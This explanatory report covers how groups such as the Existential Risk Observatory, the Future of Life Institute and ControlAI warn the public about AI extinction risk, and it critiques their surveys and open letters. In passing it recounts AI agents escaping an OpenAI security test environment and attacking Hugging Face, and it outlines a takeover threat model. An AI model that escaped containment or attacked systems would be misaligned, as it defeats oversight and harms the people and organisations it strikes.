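# Public communication about existential risk from AI: the organisations and channels that do it

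## Who warns the public about AI extinction risk, and what do they say?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity, meaning that people survive but lose the ability to decide their own future. For decades, researchers and philosophers discussed this risk mostly among themselves. Since 2023, and on a much larger scale since 2025, a loose collection of non-profit groups, video makers, authors and campaigners has tried to warn journalists, lawmakers and the general public about it. They disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and what governments should do, but they make largely the same argument.

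### The argument

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In plain steps it runs like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of a British campaign group, puts the possible arrival before 2030.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want. Engineers train today's models on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply look up which goals a model has ended up with.
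3. A system with the wrong goals could act against human interests. It would not need to hate anyone. People might just be in the way.
4. It could have the means to do great harm. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, lists engineered viruses, cyberattacks and plain persuasion in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. People may also give control away without a fight, as they delegate more and more decisions to machines.
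5. The harm could be permanent. Extinction allows no second attempt, and people who had lost control to a more capable system might have no way to take it back.

Critics dispute several of these steps, above all the step from advanced AI to human extinction. Those who accept the argument differ in how strongly they put it. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he calls the death of everyone "the most likely outcome". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*,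 he added that this was his personal view, that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. Hinton thinks 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

The vocabulary of these warnings has changed along with their audience. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, told video makers in Berkeley that ordinary people will not understand the field's technical terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how he practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that "I think we might all die" started conversations.

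Short versions can also overstate the material they are based on. ControlAI's page opens by saying that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The best-known expert statement, from 2023, says that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't say how large the risk is.

### What researchers estimate

The number that campaigners quote most readily comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). In the 2023 survey, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that further progress in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

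Such a wide gap between the median and the mean suggests that a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examines the same data and finds that the middle 90% of responses ranged from 0% to 70%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

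AI Impacts collected answers for the newest edition in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

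The doubled median probably overstates the change. People asked for a probability like this tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents change their answers. The mean rose by only about two points. The sample also has problems. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about one in ten. It also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names.

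In November 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question behind this figure does not support that reading, because it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A respondent who expects people to survive under the control of machines could still answer 10%.

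Kauk notes that superforecasters (people with a proven record of predicting world events) and AI specialists differ by roughly a factor of ten in their estimates of extinction risk. Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading companies did. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to humanity. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because the general survey question sets no date.

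Chatbots' estimates of the risk agree more closely than those of human experts. Kauk asked 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models are unlikely to have reached these estimates independently and plausibly echo what people have written, including published expert polls. If so, a member of the public who asks a chatbot may wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

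### The groups and what they want

Some organisations that warn the public about AI extinction risk want people to know about it but don't advocate a particular remedy. Others make specific demands, up to a ban on superintelligence.

| Group or channel | Country | Founded ("by" = active by then) | Main audience | Main method | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | United States | 2000 | General readers, policymakers | Books, talks, interviews | An international halt to work on superintelligence |
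| Future of Life Institute | United States | 2014 | Public, lawmakers | Open letters, advertising, grants | Human control of AI, accountability for AI companies |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Netherlands | 2021 | Public, politicians | Press articles, events, surveys | Awareness, an international treaty |
| Center for AI Safety | United States | 2022 | Researchers, policymakers | Research, public statements | Priority for extinction risk |
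| Palisade Research | United States | About 2023 | Policymakers, now also the public | Experiments on AI behaviour, video interviews | Awareness, government oversight |
| ControlAI | Britain | 2023 | Lawmakers, public | Briefings, sponsored videos, messages to representatives | A ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Netherlands | 2023 | Public, politicians | Volunteer protests and lobbying | A pause in training the most powerful systems |
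| Species | United States | By 2026 | YouTube viewers | Narrative videos | Awareness |
| Frame Fellowship | United States | By 2026 | Experienced online creators | Eight-week training programme | More content on AI's effects on society |

All the groups in the table are based in the United States or western Europe, and they work mainly in English. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. Location is only a rough guide to audience, since people in Nairobi can watch a video made in Berkeley. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born TikTok creator who took part in the Frame Fellowship, says in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". About 70% of her followers are women, and her audience is partly in East Africa and the African diaspora.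 She mostly reaches her followers by talking about work and jobs.

Coverage in smaller European languages is second-hand. Hungarian and Czech news sites covered the researcher survey and the warnings of September 2026 in some detail, but they relayed research and interviews produced by American organisations.

### From elite institutions to mass audiences

For about a decade, funding went to persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously rather than to warning the public. The Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants for this purpose, which built a supply of trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US federal government. Donors who believed that a few hundred researchers and officials would decide the outcome had little reason to pay for popular videos.

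In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a six-month pause and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement put the subject on front pages, though both still relied on the standing of their signatories. Organisations turned to creators and paid promotion in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute started a digital media programme in 2025, had funded 30 projects by the following spring, and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The eight-week Frame Fellowship took on about a dozen creators, some with a background in climate activism or book reviews, and required that 60% of what they made during the fellowship deal with AI's impact on society.

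ControlAI's figures show why a group might pay established creators instead of building its own audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew a total of just over 8,000 views, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. Ladish explains the shift differently, saying that research on how AI can evade human control had become plentiful but the field lacked people to explain it. Public irritation with AI companies, on the right as well as the left, also helped. Some of the videos do not mention extinction and only show how fast the technology is improving or how oddly existing systems behave.

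Events in 2026 then drew more public attention to the risk than any campaign had. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the isolated environment of an OpenAI security test and attacked the company Hugging Face, which made the loss of control over AI a news story. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how, within days, an argument among developers had reached many non-experts.

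Other insiders backed him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Palisade then released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania, in a Czech article on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports that their estimates of the probability of extinction range up to about one half. Palisade acknowledges that it found the speakers through personal contacts and that they are not a representative sample.

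The campaigns are hard to judge from public opinion alone, because a poll taken in late September 2026 reflects the combined effects of the sponsored videos, the break-in and the resignation.

### Reach, awareness, concern and salience

Groups that claim success may mean different things by it. Reach is the number of people shown a message, or the time they spend watching it, regardless of its effect on them. The copy of Coxon's post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced two days later showed 24.1 million views on X. A view can be counted when someone only scrolls past, so the figure doesn't measure how many people read the post or believed it.

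Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI as a possible cause of human extinction when the question doesn't mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory measures it by asking people to list events that could end humanity and counting the answers that mention AI.

Concern, meaning how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about the risk directly, tends to be high. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The interviews took place within a week of Coxon's resignation, so news coverage may explain some of this concern. But direct questions had produced large majorities well before the sponsored videos. Kestin and Soares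 (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though agreeing with a statement in a poll takes little effort.

Existential risk from AI has low salience, meaning that people rank it low among the problems they care about. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks it last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. It would presumably rank even lower on a list that also included issues such as the cost of living and health care.

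Experts show a similar pattern. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In the separate AI Impacts sample, about half put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The samples and methods differ, and both results can be right, because a person may think a disaster quite possible and still worry more about something else.

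## How does the Existential Risk Observatory work, and what do its surveys show?

The Existential Risk Observatory is a small foundation in Amsterdam that warns the public about extinction risks, above all from AI, and measures how many people are aware of them. Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, founded it in May 2021. According to Pledge Times' *Is humanity dying out due to AI?*, a translation of a Dutch article from June 2023, he learned about existential risk in 2014 from a lecture by the futurist Anders Sandberg and was surprised to find no public debate about it. The same people run both the campaign and the survey that tracks its success, which is a good reason to look closely at the survey's methods.

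### People, money and methods

The founders argued that researchers focused on research and that no organisation specialised in telling the general public about existential risk. They expected more talent, money and institutes to follow if more people knew about it. At first they counted newspaper articles, aiming for major Dutch outlets to publish at least 25% more that mentioned "existential risk" by the end of March 2022. To check whether warnings might cause panic, depression or political polarisation, they looked at how social media users had responded to earlier books and articles on the subject. They saw little sign of harm, though this check would miss anyone who was frightened and didn't post about it.

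The Existential Risk Observatory had a founding team of seven and still lists two to ten employees on LinkedIn. The founders paid for the work themselves at first. Later the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations gave what Barten calls relatively modest amounts. In an appeal for donations ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he wrote that the money would last about five months. He gave no annual budget, but wrote that about $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading media and ten in smaller outlets, $20,000 for an event, and $18,000 for a policy paper.

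By then Otto Barten counted four opinion pieces in TIME magazine and around 20 other media items in two years. He wrote one of the TIME articles, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in early 2023. His author page on the OECD's AI policy site lists another article from 26 January 2023.

The Observatory has also organised four public debates, where researchers and advocates such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn met journalists and members of parliament. It held events ahead of the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in South Korea in May 2024.

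Its main policy proposal is a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten presented in TIME and then in the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (9 May 2025). He also wrote a paper with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin on the risk thresholds, regulations and type of agreement such a treaty would need.

In June 2023 Barten and his campaign manager, Ruben Dieleman, helped start a petition that asked Dutch politicians to take control of AI development. Several former party leaders signed it. Marleen Stikker, director of the Dutch research institute Waag Futurelab, told the journalist behind the Pledge Times article that she agreed with 80% of the text but would not sign because it used the term "existential risk". She saw no scientific evidence for extinction by AI and thought that talk of it distracted from disinformation and discrimination.

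### How the Observatory counts awareness

Since December 2022 the Observatory has used a survey to estimate unprompted awareness in the United States. It works like this:

1. The Observatory recruits about 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They must be adults, live in the United States and speak fluent English.
2. Each participant lists three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable.
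3. The Observatory counts a participant as aware if AI appears anywhere in the list. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

| Survey | Share who named AI | 95% interval for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4–10% |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8–16% |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11–19% |
| December 2025 | 24% | 19–29% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 29–39% |

The Existential Risk Observatory's post with the newest figure is undated, but it was online by 19 August 2026, so the survey took place before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September and the news coverage that followed.

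### Sampling error and other errors

If the Observatory asked a different 300 people on the same day, it would get a slightly different result. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.34 and *n* = 300, this is about 5.4 percentage points.

The rise between two surveys is less certain than either result, because both contain error. For the rise from 24% to 34% the margin is:

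1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) ≈ 0.072

The rise is 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17. Awareness among this kind of participant very probably went up, but we can't tell whether by a little or a lot. The rise over the whole series, from 7% to 34%, is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

The title of the 2026 post also claims that the curve is steepening, though the text calls the acceleration somewhat speculative. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and then by about 1.25 points a month if the last survey took place in August. The difference is 0.8 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.1, so it could be zero. If the December 2025 result was low by chance, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast.

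These calculations assume that the 300 people are a random sample of American adults, but they are volunteers from a website that pays people to take part. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, warned the Observatory in 2023 that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Researchers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but the Observatory doesn't describe doing so. A constant bias would affect the trend in awareness less than the level. But if Prolific users follow technology news more closely than other people, their awareness may also rise faster.

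The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough and admits that some participants contradict themselves or don't take every question seriously, which adds more error. Barten therefore doesn't consider the 24% or the 34% very meaningful on its own, and trusts the trend across the series more.

An independent survey gives some idea of how much the share of people naming AI depends on the survey method. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Great Britain nearly the same question in summer 2024. It also used Prolific, but kept 1,452 respondents after quality checks and weighted them by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. Only 9% named AI, compared with 15% in the Observatory's US survey a few months earlier. Sampling error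 alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The countries may really differ, but the surveys also used different weighting and different rules for sorting answers.

The limit of three answers causes a further problem. A commenter on the December 2025 results pointed out that people may know about AI risk but leave it out because they consider other disasters more likely. Barten agreed in principle but doubted that this mattered much, because very few people have three other serious extinction worries. British data cast doubt on his reply. Rethink Priorities found that 58% of respondents named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. About 90% gave answers in three different categories, so most would have had to leave out another answer to name AI. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI, but the researchers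 suggest that this may be only because they named climate change less often and so had room for another answer. Similarly, the American figure for AI could rise simply because people worried less about climate change or pandemics.

A place in the top three also doesn't show how probable someone thinks the event is, or whether they care about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of US voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

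### Campaigns or news?

On its LinkedIn page, the Observatory calls on funders to judge projects by how much awareness they create, expand the most efficient ones and stop funding the rest. Its own survey series can't support such decisions because it has no comparison group. Every participant lives in the same country and sees the same news, and the published figures don't separate people who had seen a campaign from people who hadn't.

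The Observatory mostly credits the news for the rise in awareness. The first increase, from 7% to 12%, followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the Observatory suggests that media coverage of the chatbot may have caused it. At least 80% of participants in each of the April 2023 surveys had heard of ChatGPT. Barten similarly thinks that faster progress in AI and the heavy media attention during what he calls the "rogue AI summer" may have raised awareness in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during those months. Several groups were also paying for videos on a much larger scale than before, so the timing is consistent with either the news or the videos having raised awareness.

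Campaigns and news also affect each other. A journalist covering an AI incident may call a campaigner who has spent years preparing to comment, and viewers may take a sponsored video more seriously after reading about a real incident. Even with perfect records of who saw what, researchers could not fully separate the effect of campaigns from the effect of news.

A single campaign may also have too small an effect for the survey to detect. Suppose a video reaches 5% of American adults and leads 40% of them to name AI when they would not have done so before. National awareness would rise by two percentage points. To distinguish that rise from chance, the Observatory would need to question about 4,400 people in each survey instead of 300. It could learn more by asking participants where they had heard about the risk. It would get stronger evidence by showing a campaign in randomly chosen regions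 and comparing awareness there with awareness elsewhere.

### What people say after one article or video

The Observatory tried to measure the effect of media coverage more directly in two studies. In both, participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video, and then answered the same questions again (a pre–post design). Alexia Georgiadis ran the first study in December 2022 with 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, 50 for each of ten items. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023; Barten posts on the forum under his first name) lists three videos and seven articles. The videos were a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a CNN report about Stephen Hawking. CNBC, Salon, Vox, The Washington Post and the Dutch newspaper AD each published one of the articles, and another Dutch newspaper, Trouw, published two.

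Georgiadis counted an item as effective for a participant who afterwards named AI for the first time or moved it higher on the list. Items met this criterion for 26% to 64% of participants, and for 40% on average. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised this estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did. The increase was 4.3 points larger for women than for men and 3.0 points larger for people with a bachelor's degree than for people with other levels of education. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise.

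The advantage of video is hard to interpret because all three Dutch-language items were articles, so a difference between American and Dutch participants could look like a difference between video and text. The reason any single item worked is equally unclear. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that the CNN report did especially well because people respect Hawking. Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, replied that most of the video is an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that the CNBC article, which was mostly about Hawking, had an unremarkable effect.

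For the second study, in April 2023, the Observatory tested seven newer items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. It added a question asking participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Share who named AI for the first time or ranked it higher | Rise in average extinction estimate (points) | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
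| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video on the White House response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory concludes that trusted outlets persuade more people. More than 80% of participants placed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. The evidence for the Observatory's conclusion is weak. With 50 people per item, the 18-point gap between 48% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points. The items also differed in content. A report on how the White House responds to worries about AI need not explain how AI could kill anyone, and it might have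 done no better on another channel. Longer articles tended to have a larger effect, though with clear exceptions.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports what the April 2023 participants thought of a six-month pause in training systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The share who wanted AI companies to pause rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the US government to impose a pause if the companies didn't act rose from 22% to 35%. The Observatory reports a majority for halting or considering a pause, but only by counting people who answered "maybe". After Yudkowsky's article and CNN's interview with Russell, participants rated their likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The two Fox News items hardly changed that rating.

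Neither study had a control group, so we don't know how much of these shifts reflects a real change of mind. Someone who has just read that AI could wipe out humanity will easily think of AI when asked again to list possible causes of extinction. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. A control group would have read something unrelated between the two rounds of questions. A second comparison group could have read about another disaster, such as an asteroid impact, to show how much people repeat what they have just read. Kestin and Soares used a similar before-and-after approach at a public event.

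The scoring rule for the lists makes the effect look larger. It counts every participant who moves AI up but treats anyone who moves it down or drops it as showing no effect. Some people will give slightly different lists when asked twice within minutes, and the rule counts only their upward changes as successes. The average extinction estimates don't have this flaw, because decreases lower the average.

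The Observatory did not contact participants again, and its statement that about half of the effect persists comes from previous research. Barten nevertheless wrote in his appeal to donors that between 34% and 50% of readers newly connect AI with human extinction after reading the Observatory's articles, and that about half of this effect remains. He based the range on 50 participants per article. They had agreed to read the whole piece as part of a paid survey, whereas someone who comes across it in TIME can stop after the headline.

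## How do the Future of Life Institute and others use letters, advertising and grants?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also warns the public about extinction risk, but it has far more money than the Existential Risk Observatory and can afford more expensive methods. FLI is an American non-profit that began in 2014 and employs more than 35 people full-time in the United States and Europe. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who researches AI, is its president, and his co-founder Anthony Aguirre is its chief executive. FLI has also campaigned on nuclear and autonomous weapons, though most of its recent public work concerns AI.

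Some of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) communication serves people who already follow the subject. Its podcast has published more than 140 episodes since 2015, according to its *Communications* page. More than 70,000 people receive its newsletter. To reach everyone else, FLI relies on open letters, advertising and grants to people with their own audiences.

### Where FLI's money comes from

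Elon Musk paid for FLI's first grants to AI safety researchers shortly after it began. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave much more. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, puts his gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. FLI uses part of it as an endowment. FLI writes on its *Finances* page that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it accepts no money from governments, big technology companies or companies that want to build artificial general intelligence.

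The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, and $46.2 million in 2025. Grants to other charities account for about two-thirds of the increase. In 2025, FLI spent $26.7 million on these grants and $5.8 million on its own media and outreach.

A single donor provided 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025, according to note 2 in its *Financial Statements* for that year, although FLI mentions more than 1,800 donations over the years. FLI received $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit with FLI's executive director on its board, so Lightcone must be that donor. Lightcone probably also holds the endowment that FLI says covered the gap between its income and its spending, because FLI itself had only $4.3 million in net assets at the end of the year. This backing lets FLI run a large campaign without first asking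 the public to pay for it.

### How an open letter works

An open letter costs little to produce. The organiser writes a short text, persuades well-known people to sign it before publication, and then usually lets anyone add their name. The well-known signatories make the letter newsworthy, particularly if they rarely agree about anything else.

Organisers also want to change what people are willing to say in public. Suppose many researchers privately worry about extinction but expect their colleagues to find the idea eccentric. Each keeps quiet and takes the others' silence as disagreement. A public list of names can end this, because everyone can see who else is worried and knows that others can see it too, which game theorists call common knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, said that creating common knowledge was one purpose of its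 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, and FLI used almost the same words two years later.

A more precise open letter shows governments and companies more clearly what its signatories want, but it attracts fewer signatures, because every detail gives somebody a reason not to sign. Four letters published between 2023 and 2026 made this trade-off differently.

| Letter | Organiser | What the signatories ask for | Who signed | Signatures |
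|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | AI laboratories should stop training the most advanced systems for at least six months | Researchers, Elon Musk, members of the public | More than 30,000 |
| Statement on AI Risk, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Priority for reducing extinction risk, with no particular measure | AI researchers, heads of AI companies | Hundreds at publication |
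| Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | FLI | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | Scientists, politicians, clergy, celebrities, members of the public | 71,390 by 26 July 2026 |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | AI company employees, with help from two non-profits | US support for developing ways to slow AI down | Employees of leading AI companies | 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |

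### The two letters of 2023

FLI published the pause letter in the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter went viral, according to *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, a report by the news agency AFP published on TAG24.

The online form at first accepted names without checking them, so the list included people who had never signed, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. False names damage a letter that relies on its signatories for attention, because opponents can use them to dismiss the genuine ones. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety avoided this problem by confirming its signatories through email or personal contact, as its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explains.

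Because FLI had asked for a six-month pause, anyone could check whether the companies complied, and they didn't. Cuthbertson (2026), in *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi*, a Turkish translation of an article for The Independent, writes that the industry ignored FLI's appeals and that some people who signed in 2023 later started their own AI ventures. One of them, Musk, founded the AI company xAI within months.

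FLI sees more success in politics. It writes in its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) that the urgency of that year carried over into stricter European AI rules, hearings in the US Congress and the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. These events did follow the letter, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the European Union had been negotiating its AI law since 2021. The Observatory's surveys can't separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's, because the letter and ChatGPT's first months both fall between the first two surveys.

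The Center for AI Safety asked for less than FLI and won over the people FLI had wanted to stop. The key part of its one-sentence, 22-word statement reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which a chief executive could endorse while continuing to train larger models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. According to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's did not.

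Some journalists distrusted these signatures for that reason. The Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. After all, people who warn that their product might end the world also imply that it is very powerful.

The statement has lasted better than the pause letter, because the period for the six-month pause it proposed soon ran out. Campaigners still quote the statement, and in September 2026 FLI was using a close paraphrase in its appeal to video makers. It gave campaigners an answer to the objection that no serious expert believes in the risk, but their use of it doesn't show how many other people it convinced.

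### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI made another demand, this time without a deadline. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports doing so. FLI also sought signatories from well outside computer science. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, reports more than 1,000 signatories at publication, including Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

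The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers wanted to appeal to President Trump's supporters while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama, signed too.

The 30-word call for a prohibition can be read in different ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He understood it as a requirement that companies take adequate safety measures first.

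Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to implement. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both have a point, since a thirty-word statement is too short to describe a system of inspections, and few experts will design one for a policy that nobody appears to want. The statement's two conditions for ending the ban are also vague, because it doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree or how much public support counts as strong. Governments could therefore accept the principle and still disagree about when the ban should end.

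On the same day, FLI released a poll of US adults. Only 5% supported the present, unregulated development of advanced AI, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. The poll doesn't support Tegmark's summary that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because people who didn't choose the status quo may have had no opinion or may have wanted a race under better rules. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for FLI's position. The poll measured opinion before most respondents could have heard of the statement, so it can't show that the statement changed anyone's mind.

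Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on its *Statement on Superintelligence* by the evening of the first day, and the total soon passed 50,000. On 26 July 2026 the counter stood at 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most people therefore signed while the launch was still in the news. The total is more than twice that of the pause letter, but signing takes a few seconds, and people who agree with a letter are far more likely to come across the form than people who don't.

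### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

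The employees address the government because they think no company can solve the problem alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the difficulty to a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. If one AI company slows down while its rivals carry on, it loses its lead and the world gains little safety. An agreement that governments can check and enforce would change this.

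The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among the letter's signatories Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter. A day after publication, Nolan (2026) put the number of signatories above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the programmer Simon Willison gave a total of 1,324 in early August.

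The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, attributes this breadth to the letter's wording. The letter used "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", called for preparation instead of action, and did not specify how bad the danger might be. People could sign without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone or that the time to slow down has come.

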